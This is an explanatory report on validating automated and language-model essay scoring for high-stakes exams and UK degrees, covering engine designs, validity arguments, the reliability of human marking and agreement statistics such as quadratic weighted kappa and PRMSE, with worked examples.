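# Automated essay scoring in high-stakes assessment: how it is validated, what it gets wrong, and why some institutions use it only as a check

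## How automated essay scoring works and where it is used

Automated essay scoring uses software to grade extended writing. It appeals to testing companies because they handle so many essays. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, reports that candidates for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012.

Most research on automated essay scoring concerns short pieces. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper for Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, puts the usual length at about 300 words and notes that the marks mostly reward quality of writing rather than content. A university essay in history or law is several times longer and is marked largely on content, so results from one setting should be applied to the other with caution.

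An assessment is high-stakes when its result decides something important for the student, such as a qualification, a degree class or permission to move into the next year. The construct is the ability that examiners want the assessment to measure, for instance reasoning from evidence in writing. Reliability is about consistency, and classical test theory gives it an exact form:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of the marks actually given

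The true score is the average mark a piece of work would get from a very large number of qualified markers. If markers differed widely and only at random, most of the spread in marks would be noise and the ratio would be low.

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a mark. A scoring program can be consistent without being valid. Nobody would accept a program that simply counted words as a measure of writing, though it would always give the same essay the same mark. It could even agree with human markers, since Attali and Burstein (2006) point out in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that length alone can match human marks almost as well as a second human marker does.

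### From punched cards to language models

The field goes back to Project Essay Grade, which began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), its founder, Ellis Page, distinguished the qualities a human marker cares about, such as apt choice of words, from the features a computer of the time could count, such as the share of uncommon words. He called the qualities "trins" (intrinsic variables) and their countable stand-ins "proxes" (approximations). At least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted thirty proxes in each. A regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements, and its predictions correlated with those judgements at .71. Average word length was among the best single predictors. In a further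 trial on 138 essays, the correlations among four teachers and the computer all lay between .44 and .61, and the computer could not be distinguished from the teachers by its correlations.

Automated scoring did not spread until desktop computers became common, because preparing essays for a computer had been too expensive. In 1999 e-rater, an engine from the American testing organisation ETS, became the first used in a large high-stakes programme, the GMAT for business schools. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a public competition in which 201 entrants tried to predict human marks on answers to eight essay questions. Researchers have used those essays, known as the ASAP data, to test scoring systems ever since. In research, neural networks overtook systems based on hand-built features from about 2016, and general language models came into use in the 2020s, though all three kinds of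 system remain current.

### Engines that measure text features

The second version of e-rater, a feature-based engine that Attali and Burstein describe in full, starts with ten measurements of an essay to arrive at a mark. Four are rates of error or weakness in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and style. For each, the engine adds one to the count, divides by the number of words and takes a logarithm, which stops a few very faulty essays from dominating the scale.

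Two features measure structure, using a separate program that labels the parts of the essay as thesis, main point, supporting idea and so on. The organisation feature measures how far these parts differ from those of a standard five-paragraph essay, with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion. A fourth point receives no extra credit. The development feature is the average length of the parts. Two more features measure how rare and how long the words are.

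The last pair compares the essay's vocabulary with that of essays which humans have already marked. Each word in the essay gets a weight:

weight = (frequency of the word ÷ frequency of the essay's commonest word) × log(N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of essays in the training set and n is the number that contain the word, so a word that appears in nearly every essay gets little weight. The engine compares the resulting profile with the profile of essays at each mark from 1 to 6. It records which mark's essays the new essay most resembles and how similar it is to the essays marked 6.

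The engine then puts the ten measurements on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. The weights can come from a regression on human-marked essays or from experts who decide what ought to count. In Attali and Burstein's tests, organisation and development carried the most weight, and the two vocabulary comparisons made up only 15% of the total on average. Finally, the engine rescales the results to match the average and spread of a human marker's scores. Without this step, marks from a regression bunch towards the middle (compression), so weak essays get marks that are too high and strong essays get marks that are too low.

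According to ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, a public description of the product, the engine stores its weights and applies one formula to every new essay, so the same essay always gets the same mark. An expert can also trace the mark feature by feature and find, for example, that an essay lost marks because it lacked a conclusion. That was harder with the first e-rater, which drew on more than sixty features. Its developers ran a separate regression for each essay question, as *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (1998) explains, so a feature could affect the mark on one question but not on another. Even in the later version, the expert can trace only proxies, which may or may not amount to good writing.

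### Neural networks trained on marked essays

A neural network also learns from human-marked essays, but its developers don't specify which features to measure. *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early design. The software turns each word into a list of numbers and feeds these lists to the network one at a time. After each word, the network updates an internal state, which is also a list of numbers. The state after the last word represents the whole essay, and a linear formula converts it into a mark. In training, the software squares the difference between that mark and the human one, then adjusts every number in the system slightly to reduce the error. Over many essays, this tunes the network to whatever patterns best predict human marks.

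Early results varied largely because of how the systems were evaluated, rather than because of the networks themselves. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) compares two 2016 systems tested on the Hewlett essays. They scored .76 and .96 on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Critics objected that the higher figure came from pooling questions whose maximum marks ranged from 4 to 60. In such a pool, you can infer a good deal about a student's mark just from which question they answered.

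Developers now usually take a network that has learned the patterns of language from a large body of text and train it further on marked essays. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained six such networks on American school writing, with about 12,700 responses to each of three questions. For each question, one network marked Expression and another marked Conventions (grammar and mechanics). Agreement with human marks was high, at .78 to .89.

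A network that outputs a number gives the same essay the same mark every time, as long as its weights are fixed. In her comparison, Williamson says that networks trained from scratch are consistent in this way. She says language models with further training on marked work are "not necessarily" consistent, though she expects them to vary less than a model that works from a prompt alone. Consistency depends largely on whether the system computes its mark directly or generates it as text.

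It is hard to trace how a neural network arrived at a mark, because its millions of weights do not correspond to anything a marker would recognise. Researchers therefore study its behaviour from outside. Hemenway and Wolfe measured 61 readable features of each response and built a second model to predict the network's marks from them. This model accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in the marks. For Expression, the most important features fitted the rubric closely. For Conventions, only 12% to 18% of the top features' importance came from features that fitted the rubric, because general signs of a cohesive, complete answer outweighed grammar. The network's marks may have depended on the wrong features, the grammar measurements may have been too crude, or the one researcher who matched features to the rubric may have missed some links. The study does not establish which explanation is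 correct. A second model of this kind describes a pattern across thousands of marks, which is not enough to explain why a particular student's essay got a 3.

### Language models given a prompt and a rubric

A general language model can mark an essay without being trained on marked work. A program assembles a text that contains an instruction, a mark scale, the essay and usually a rubric. The model continues that text one fragment at a time, and the program extracts the mark from the result. This appeals to exam boards because exam papers rarely repeat questions, as Williamson notes, so a trained system often has no marked answers to learn from. A single general model could in principle mark answers to any question.

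The model has learned from a vast body of general text that the exam board did not choose and cannot fully list. Human judgement enters through the prompt, and its wording affects the marks. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared two prompts in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. The short one told the model it was an expert essay grader and gave only the scale and the names of the qualities to mark. The long one added the full rubric. On some 24,700 school essays with a single overall mark, the rubric raised the best model's agreement with humans from .53 to .60 and cut its average under-marking from 0.39 of a mark to 0.05, on a six-point scale. On another set, where the model had to mark six separate qualities, the rubric lowered agreement from .32 to .24. These were openly downloadable models, well behind today's best, so the figures are dated, but editing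 a prompt probably still changes how a model marks.

A language model may give the same essay different marks on different runs. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and a setting called temperature governs how often the software picks one other than the most likely. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) traced between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation in essay marks to this setting, depending on the model. A temperature of zero reduces the variation but does not guarantee identical results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had models judge answers to questions, it cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. The remaining variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely fragments. Some models do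 not allow a temperature of zero. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) could not be run below a temperature of 1, and one of them gave the same student's programming assignment totals up to 6.5 points apart over five runs.

Most repeat marks agree closely, so instability is not the main worry. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had one model mark 60 essays six times at zero temperature. Its rankings correlated with one another at about .85, but with the human ranking at only about .1. Averaging over more runs would have made the model's ranking more stable without correcting it.

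An expert also cannot trace the mark to its causes. A language model can write a justification for its mark, but Williamson cites research showing that the reasoning steps a model reports may not be the process that led to its answer. The provider may also update the model without notice, and last year's evidence would then describe a different system.

### Where machine marks count

A machine can have one of three roles in essay scoring. In sole marking, the machine's mark is the result unless something triggers human marking. In contributory scoring, the institution combines the machine's mark with a human one. In check scoring, the institution uses the machine's mark only to decide which human marks are doubtful and send them to another person, and never counts it in the result.

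Some tests use the machine mark alone, some count it towards the score, and others use it only as a check. Aull (2024), in *Retrospective. Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, lists WritePlacer, an American college placement test, among those that use the machine mark alone. Zhang classed this family of placement tests as low-stakes, though a college may use the result to decide which courses a new student can take. According to Zhang, the e-rater software contributed to the essay score in TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants, and acted as a check in the GRE. Ofqual does not allow software to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates. Most exam answers in England are still handwritten, so software would have to transcribe them before marking them, and might correct a student's mistakes unnoticed.

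### How marks become a degree class

UK universities award most honours degrees in classes. An average of 70 or above earns a First, 60–69 an upper second (2:1), 50–59 a lower second (2:2) and 40–49 a Third. Universities calculate this average from module marks, each of which combines coursework and exams in set proportions. They weight each module by its credits, which usually add up to 120 a year. Typically the first year does not count towards the class, and the final year counts for more than the second. Universities set their own formulas, and many have extra rules for students just below a boundary.

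Suppose the final year makes up two thirds of the degree average. A 20-credit module in that year is worth 20/120 × 2/3, or one ninth, of the whole, and an essay that counts for half the module is worth one eighteenth. If a machine marks that essay six marks too low, the student's average falls by a third of a mark, which changes the degree class only for someone very close to a boundary. If it marks every piece of a strong student's work six marks too low, an average of 72 becomes 66 and a First becomes a 2:1. Consistent errors like these shift the average more than random ones, which partly cancel across a degree. Averaging protects students less when the decision is whether they can progress, because they usually have to pass each module separately. With a pass mark of 40, a single 38 that should have been a 42 can mean a resit.

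## Stating what a mark must show and collecting human marks to test it against

A university that makes a student resit because of a 38 is drawing a conclusion about what the student can do. The usual way to examine such a conclusion is argument-based validation, which the American measurement theorist Michael Kane developed. The institution writes down each step between the student's essay and the decision, then looks for evidence that supports the step and evidence that would break it. Williamson recommends the approach for machine marking and reproduces a version that Shaw and Crisp designed for curriculum-based exams. For a mark, it comes down to four claims:

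- Scoring: the mark reflects how well the essay meets the criteria.
- Generalisation: the student would get a similar mark on another suitable question and from another marker.
- Extrapolation: the mark reflects an ability that the student also has outside the assessment.
- Decision: the mark is a good enough basis for what the institution does with it.

Each claim depends on the one before it, so strong evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another. A claim can fail even before marking starts. If a question asks only for a summary, no marker can tell from the answers whether students can reason from evidence.

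### The chain for a writing requirement

Suppose a university admits students to the second year only if they pass a 1,000-word essay that argues from a set of sources. A language model gives the only mark, and the pass mark is 40. The university wants a pass to show that the student can reason from evidence in writing well enough for second-year work.

For the scoring claim, the university first needs criteria that describe this ability. Williamson notes that English exams may describe the ability they assess only weakly and rely on examiners' sense of quality in their subject, and university coursework is probably similar. Subject experts then read essays at every level of mark, especially between about 35 and 45, and judge whether each essay deserves its mark. The university compares the machine's marks with human ones and tests the machine on blank, off-topic and copied answers. It also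 has to check that the machine considers the whole essay. Williamson points out that, without further evidence, nobody would know if a model had based its mark on the first half alone. One simple check would be to swap the second halves of strong and weak essays and see whether the marks change.

Testing generalisation requires more than one essay per student. If a student gets 44 on a question about prisons and would have got 36 on one about housing, the pass depended on the question. The university could ask a trial group to answer both, have several people mark each essay, and run the machine on each several times. It would be particularly useful to test whether the machine's mark on one essay predicts the human mark on the other, because the quirks of a single essay can't then influence both marks.

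For extrapolation, the university compares the marks with other evidence of the same ability, such as second-year essays. Human marks on the requirement provide a standard. If they predict performance on later essays clearly better than the machine's marks do, the machine's marks probably leave out something that matters. Students who fail never reach the second year, so they have no later essays to compare. A trial year in which nobody is held back would solve this problem.

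The decision claim depends on what happens around the pass mark, which overall agreement can hide. For example, the machine might fail 80 of 1,000 students where a panel of experts would have failed 60, with 40 students on both lists. The machine and the panel would then agree on 94% of students, but the panel would have passed half of those the machine failed. The university also needs to know what follows from the decision: whether a resit helps, whether students who only just passed can cope, and whether students start to write differently because a machine is marking. Each of the four claims has to hold for every sizeable group of students, or the mark is unfair to some of them.

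The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes and on the machine's role. The most evidence is needed when the machine is the only marker. If the machine only checked human marks, the university could make the narrower claim that large disagreements with the machine identify human marks worth rechecking.

### Predicting human marks, complementing them or improving on them

The evidence needed also depends on what the institution wants the machine to do. Williamson takes four possible aims from earlier work by a namesake, the American researcher David Williamson: to predict human marks, to replicate human marking, including its faults, to complement it, or to improve on it.

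Predicting human marks is the easiest aim to test, because any method that agrees well enough with human markers meets it. An institution whose only evidence is agreement can therefore claim only that its machine predicts human marks. Its case then depends entirely on those marks, because if they are a poor guide to reasoning, a machine that predicts them perfectly is an equally poor guide. Williamson says that the validity of human marking often limits how strong the argument for the machine can be.

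An institution that wants the machine to complement human markers has to show that the two together mark better than a human alone. The usual argument is that people judge content and meaning, while the machine is more consistent on the features it can measure. The institution could test whether the combined mark predicts a further human mark, or the student's later performance, better than the first human mark does.

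Agreement with ordinary examiners is a poor test of whether a machine marks better than they do. A better machine would disagree with them where they were wrong, but a worse machine would disagree with them too. To tell the two apart, the institution needs a better standard than ordinary marking, such as the average judgement of many experts.

Disagreements of the same size can also differ in kind. Williamson cites ETS guidance that distinguishes idiosyncratic differences between two people from the systematic differences that a machine can add. Two examiners might differ by five marks in either direction, on different essays each time, while a machine might mark every essay with an unusual structure five marks too low, which always hurts the same sort of student.

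### What language models add to the evidence needed

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, compare the evidence that human markers, feature-based engines and language models need. An engine that learned from human marks has a link back to them. If the markers applied the criteria well, and the engine predicts their marks well, that supports the engine. A language model working from a prompt alone has no such link, and nobody can inspect its weights to see whether they match the rubric. The researchers, who worked at ETS, therefore ask for everything that a feature-based engine needs, as far as it applies, and more:

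- The institution records why it chose the model, ideally after trials of several.
- It keeps the wording of the prompt, the results of other wordings, and the reasons for any examples or further training that it gave the model.
- It has the model mark the same set of essays again in each marking period. A change in those marks then points to a change in the model and not in the students. It also decides in advance how much variation is acceptable.
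- Experts compare the model's written reasons with the reasons they would give themselves.
- It reports what is known about the model's training data and about its record on fairness.

The written reasons deserve less weight than the rest, because they may not be how the model reached its mark.

Casabianca and colleagues then tried to assemble this evidence for GPT-4, which marked 1,581 responses from the GRE, TOEFL and Praxis Core, an American test for trainee teachers. GPT-4's agreement with human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was .76 for the GRE, .67 for Praxis and .55 for TOEFL. The older e-rater engine agreed with them more closely on all three, at .88, .84 and .60. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 typically gave one point too many to responses that humans had marked 1, 2 or 3, and one too few to those marked 6.

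GPT-4 is out of date, but the gaps in the evidence would matter for any model. Casabianca and colleagues hadn't repeated the marking at different times, compared the marks with other parts of the tests, or analysed how the model treated odd responses. Their sample was too small to compare groups of test-takers. Content experts found the model's reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to support using GPT-4's marks in these high-stakes tests unless the testing programme combined them with e-rater's marks, human marks or both. They also warned that gathering the missing evidence could cost much of what a language model appears to save.

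One of their results shows that machine marks can agree closely with a human's while the rest of the argument for using them remains unproven. On 123 TOEFL responses marked by two humans, the second human's marks correlated more strongly with the average of GPT-4's and e-rater's marks (.84) than with the first human's (.70). But the researchers pointed out that this doesn't establish that the machines agreed for appropriate reasons, and they still wanted people to evaluate the scores.

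Researchers disagree about whether anyone can complete the scoring claim for a system that nobody can see into. According to Williamson, Ferrara and Qunbar think that demanding full transparency would rule out AI marking altogether. They would accept the marks if people could explain a significant portion of the features behind them, those features were relevant to the ability being tested, and the marks were at least as accurate as human ones. Williamson replies that "significant" needs a definition and suggests measuring it by the share of variation in marks that explainable features account for. That probably isn't enough on its own, because features can account for most of the variation without fitting the rubric, as Hemenway and Wolfe's results for Conventions showed.

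### How far human markers agree

The human marks in these comparisons are uncertain too. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) brings together the main figures for UK universities. In Laming's 1990 study of a university exam, pairs of markers who could not see each other's marks produced correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on the compulsory units of a psychology degree. Correlations were lower on optional units, where some were too weak to distinguish from chance. According to Corsi and colleagues, reviews such as Meadows and Billington (2005) report results across almost the whole possible range, depending on the task, the subject and the number of students.

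If two markers are equally good and make independent errors, the correlation between them equals the reliability of a single mark. At a correlation of 0.47, 53% of the variance in marks is noise, while at 0.93 only 7% is. These are very different standards for a machine to meet. Both figures come from British degree courses and are decades old, so a university would do better to measure its own markers than to use either one.

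Markers on standardised tests can agree much more closely. In data from Casabianca and colleagues, two human markers' scores correlated at .90 on the GRE and .94 on Praxis, but only .70 on TOEFL. These markers had trained on a shared rubric, had to qualify before each session, and used scales of five or six points.

Ofqual has far more data on GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at about 16 and 18, because exam boards check their examiners during live marking. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes the usual method, called seeding. Senior examiners set a "definitive" mark for an answer, and the marking software inserts that answer into other examiners' work, where it looks like any other. Seeds typically make up about 5% of what an examiner marks. In physics in 2015, 95% of some 2.2 million seed marks matched the definitive mark exactly. In English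 the figure was about 50% per question, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. Exact agreement fell steeply as questions carried more marks.

A 2018 update under the same title converts these differences into grades. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira first measured the average and the spread of examiners' errors on each question, then combined them over the whole qualification. Because different examiners usually mark different questions, they treated the errors as independent:

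variance of the error in the total = sum of the variances of the errors on each question

Ten questions with a standard deviation of 1 mark each therefore give a total with a standard deviation of about 3.2 marks, not 10, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The researchers next calculated how likely an error was to move a student across a grade boundary. With a standard deviation of 4 marks and no overall bias, a script 4 marks above a boundary has a 16% chance of falling below it, and a script 12 marks above has almost no chance. Finally, they averaged these chances over the marks students got.

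In data from summer 2017, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. Rhead and colleagues also reviewed international studies, in which exact agreement on six-mark questions ranged from 46% to 75%. As far as they could compare, exams in England were broadly in that range. In a letter of May 2025, Ofqual still relied on its research into marking consistency and called marking "generally good across the system".

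Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* accepts that expert examiners can give the same answer different but equally legitimate marks. The seeding data record only one of these marks, so the probability of getting a legitimate grade must be higher than the published 0.52, and the figure doesn't mean that nearly half the grades were wrong. Even when examiners' marks differ legitimately, though, a student's grade can depend on who marked the paper.

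These figures may also make university marking look more reliable than it is. An exam total averages the errors of several examiners over many questions, which can't happen when one lecturer gives a long essay a single mark out of 100.

### Choosing the markers

The cleanest comparison uses blind double marking, in which two people independently mark the same essays as the machine. This measures how closely human markers agree on those essays. If the second marker can see the first mark, the two will probably agree more closely, making human marking look more reliable than it is.

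Universities more often have a single moderated mark, which one person gives and a colleague reviews. Corsi and colleagues had only marks of this kind for their 761 psychology assignments. They could measure how far each machine's marks were from the official ones, but not how far a second lecturer's would have been, so they turned to Laming and Dracup. They also could not fully separate the machines' errors from noise in the human marks, which lowers the measured agreement of even a perfect machine.

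The rule for settling a final mark also affects how high the human marks are. Some exam boards that double-mark a sample take the higher of the two marks unless they differ by more than a set amount, as Rhead and colleagues explain, while others take the senior examiner's. If each marker's errors had a standard deviation of 5 marks and the higher mark always counted, the final marks would average nearly 3 marks too high, and an unbiased machine would seem to mark too harshly.

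More markers make a steadier standard. If r is the correlation between two single markers, and their errors are independent, then the reliability of the average of k markers is:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Correlation between two markers | One marker | Average of two | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

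Extra markers improve reliability much more where agreement is poor. Even so, the average of four markers at the bottom of Laming's range is less reliable than one marker at the top of Dracup's. Averaging can't remove an error that all the markers share, such as a dislike of an unfamiliar style.

Casabianca and colleagues suggest another way to reduce noise: using marks from subject experts instead of a large pool of ordinary markers. The institution should then compare its ordinary markers with the same experts. If it compares them with one another instead, their errors will make the machine look better than it should. When the standard is an average of several people's marks, it is fairer to compare each marker with the average of the others, because including a marker's own mark inflates their agreement with it.

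### Choosing the essays

A random sample is the only simple way to find out how often machine and human marks will differ in normal use. *Reliability of marking in eight GCE examinations* used such a sample, with a senior examiner re-marking the scripts of 200 randomly selected candidates in each subject. Seeds are a less certain guide because examiners choose them. Rhead and colleagues warn that easy seeds make marking look more consistent than it is, while unusually hard ones make it look less consistent. In their earlier report, they note that examiners might agree perfectly about a high-mark question only because the seeds were blank answers.

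Difficult essays are better for finding out why markers disagree. For *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues chose exam scripts that schools had sent back for review. Groups of experienced examiners in biology and English language marked some scripts afresh and reviewed the original marks on others. The researchers then selected 120 answers with revealing patterns of disagreement and discussed them with the examiners. Some disagreements were mistakes, where an examiner had broken the procedure or lost concentration. Others were legitimate, because examiners were unsure what a student meant, the most common problem in biology, or held different views of what counted as quality, the most common problem in English.

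Morin and colleagues say that these scripts are unlikely to represent most of those that examiners mark, so their results don't show how often examiners disagree in general. But the distinction between marking errors and disagreements about quality is useful to anyone preparing marks to compare with a machine's. If an examiner overlooked a page, the institution should correct the mark before using it. If examiners disagree about what quality means, a third mark won't resolve the disagreement, and the institution has to tighten the criteria or accept a range of marks. In the writing requirement, such disagreement would weaken the scoring claim itself, whoever did the marking.

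Random samples, however, contain little of the work that matters most for a pass mark. If 2% of students fail, 200 random essays will include about four fails. Corsi and colleagues had only five Third-class assignments from Cambridge, and none of them was in the random fifth of each university's work set aside for choosing prompts. A university testing its pass mark therefore needs extra essays with marks around 40 and below. It should report the results for these separately or weight them back to their true share, because including more very weak and very strong work tends to raise the correlation even when the marking is no better.

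The essays used for choosing a model or prompt should not be used again in the final test, because they would make the system look better than it is. The test essays should also come from the same student population, and be written under the same conditions, as those the machine will mark. Corsi and colleagues relied on volunteers, whose marks may differ from those of the whole year group. Students who know that a machine will mark their work may also write differently, putting their effort into whatever they think will raise their mark. Researchers can't measure how well the machine would mark such writing by testing it on essays that students wrote for a lecturer.

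## Calculating agreement between machine and human marks

Once people and a machine have marked the same essays, an institution can calculate how closely the marks match. It can do this in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same machine. The invented example below covers 100 essays marked on a scale from 1 to 4, with human marks in the rows and machine marks in the columns.

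| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Human 2 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Human 3 | 0 | 8 | 30 | 2 | 40 |
| Human 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 9 | 34 | 47 | 10 | 100 |

### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from the machine and the human. In the example, these essays lie on the diagonal of the table and make up 66% of the total (6 + 22 + 30 + 8). Adjacent agreement here means the share of essays whose two marks differ by at most one point, which is 100% in the example.

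These figures are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on the scale. ETS warns in its *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) that agreement rates tend to be higher when a scale has few points and when most marks fall in the same place. A machine that gave every essay a 3 would still match the human mark exactly 40% of the time and come within one point 90% of the time. High adjacent agreement on a four-point scale is therefore weak evidence that the machine marks accurately.

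Marks out of 100 create the opposite problem, because two careful markers will seldom choose the same number. Researchers can instead report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the two marks, regardless of direction. In the example, it is 0.34 of a mark.

### Correlation and the difference in averages

Correlation measures to what extent essays with higher human marks also get higher machine marks. It is 1 when the pairs of marks lie on a rising straight line and 0 when the human and machine marks have no linear relationship. In the example it is 0.78.

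Correlation does not measure whether marks are too high or too low overall. If a machine marked every essay exactly ten marks out of 100 too low, its marks would correlate perfectly with the human marks, but a student given 65 by the human marker would drop from a 2:1 to a 2:2. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which brings together 65 studies, therefore uses quadratic weighted kappa instead of correlation where a study reported both.

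The standardised mean difference picks up the constant error that correlation misses:

standardised mean difference = (average machine mark − average human mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

The averages in the example are 2.58 for the machine and 2.70 for the human. Some researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation of the human marks, which is 0.90 here and gives −0.13. Others divide it by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of marks, which gives −0.14. The minus sign means that the machine is harsher.

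Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this statistic. If a machine marked half the essays a point too high and the other half a point too low, the statistic would be zero, just as it would with perfect agreement. In the example, the machine marks 23 essays lower than the human marker and 11 higher, but the statistic shows only the net difference.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

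QWK = 1 − (sum of squared differences in the actual marks ÷ sum of squared differences expected by chance)

In the example, 34 essays differ by one mark, so the actual sum is 34. The chance figure is the sum expected if the human and the machine each gave out the same number of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, but to essays picked at random. The expected number of essays in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. For instance, 20 × 47 ÷ 100 gives 9.4 essays with a 4 from the human and a 3 from the machine. Multiplying each expected number by the squared difference between the two marks and adding the results gives 144.8. QWK is therefore 1 − 34/144.8, or about 0.77. The machine that always gives a 3 scores exactly 0.

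Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the difference between the machine and human marks, so one essay that is three marks out counts as much as nine essays that are one mark out. That suits high-stakes marking, where a single large error can do serious harm.

A formula in Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows how QWK relates to the other statistics. Here m stands for the machine and h for the human, and SD is the standard deviation:

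QWK ≈ correlation × [2 × SDm × SDh ÷ (SDm² + SDh² + (difference in averages)²)]

The part in square brackets is 1 when the two sets of marks have the same average and spread, and smaller otherwise. In the example it is 0.98, which brings the correlation of 0.78 down to a QWK of 0.77. Harshness and compression therefore lower QWK, but only a little when they are mild. QWK also combines them with ranking errors in one number, so nobody can tell from a low QWK which fault caused it.

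The choice of essays can change QWK a great deal. If the institution had tested only the 70 essays that the human marked 2 or 3, exact agreement would have risen to 74%, but QWK would have fallen to 0.60. The machine would be no different, but the essays would differ less from one another, so even random marks would be fairly close to the human's. ETS adds that QWK tends to be lower on scales with fewer points. These effects make it risky to compare QWK values from different tests, or to rely on fixed labels such as those Li and colleagues adopted, "good" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "very good" for anything higher.

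### Students who lose the top band

The human marker gave 20 essays a 4, the top band, and the machine gave 12 of them a 3. The machine matched 75% of the human's 3s and 73% of the 2s, but only 40% of the 4s. If a 4 meant a First, using the machine's marks would cut the number of Firsts from 20 to 10.

An institution would not notice this from any of the overall statistics. All 12 errors are of a single mark, so adjacent agreement counts them as agreement and QWK penalises them only lightly. The average difference is small because it is spread over all 100 essays. Similar compression appears outside these invented figures, in a case that ETS works through for a five-point writing task. The engine's marks correlated with human marks at .78 but had a standard deviation of only 0.75, against 0.96 for the humans, who gave more 1s and 5s.

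An institution can avoid being misled by publishing the whole table and reporting agreement separately at each boundary that matters. It also needs to know how many of the 20 top essays a second human marker would have moved down, because some of the machine's apparent errors may be noise in the first human's marks. Finally, it needs more than 20 such essays. The machine lowered the marks of 12, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

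Overall figures can also hide differences between questions. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) trained a neural network on the Hewlett essays. Its marks had good internal consistency (.77 to .92), but when they compared human and machine marks across topics, they found signs of unfairness.

### Comparing the machine with the true score

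All the statistics so far treat the human mark as correct. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation to show how misleading that can be. The simulation generated 10,000 true scores, then added random errors to create marks from 200 imaginary human markers and 25 imaginary machines. The human markers were split into four groups, and the average correlation between pairs of markers ranged from 0.40 in the least consistent group to 0.80 in the most consistent. The same marks from one machine correlated at 0.69 with the average of two markers from the least consistent group and at 0.86 with the average of two from the most consistent.

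The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) corrects for noise in the human marks:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine marks and true scores ÷ variance of the true scores)

Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 for a machine that predicts true scores perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than giving every essay the average mark. Nobody can observe a true score, but a sample of double-marked essays is enough to estimate how much of the variation in human marks is error. If the errors are random, the institution can subtract this amount from the total disagreement between machine and human marks to estimate the machine's own error.

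Suppose the marks of two human markers in the example would correlate at 0.80. The variance of the human marks is 0.81, so 80% of it, or 0.648, comes from true scores and the remaining 0.162 is error. The average squared difference between machine and human marks is 0.34. Subtracting the human error of 0.162 leaves 0.178 as the machine's own error, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.178/0.648, or about 0.73. If the human marks correlated at 0.90, the same table would give a PRMSE of about 0.64, because human error would account for less of the disagreement.

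In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, PRMSE for the same machine stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 whichever group of markers they used, close to the true value of 0.80. PRMSE also gave the correct ranking of machines when their scores were compared with those of different markers, while the usual statistics did not.

The drawback is the amount of double marking. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-marked essays, chosen at random, though 500 might be enough if the two markers' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 essays and inconsistent markers, some of their estimates were around 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1. Few university modules have 500 students, so a university would usually have to pool essays from several modules or years and assume that marking standards were the same throughout.

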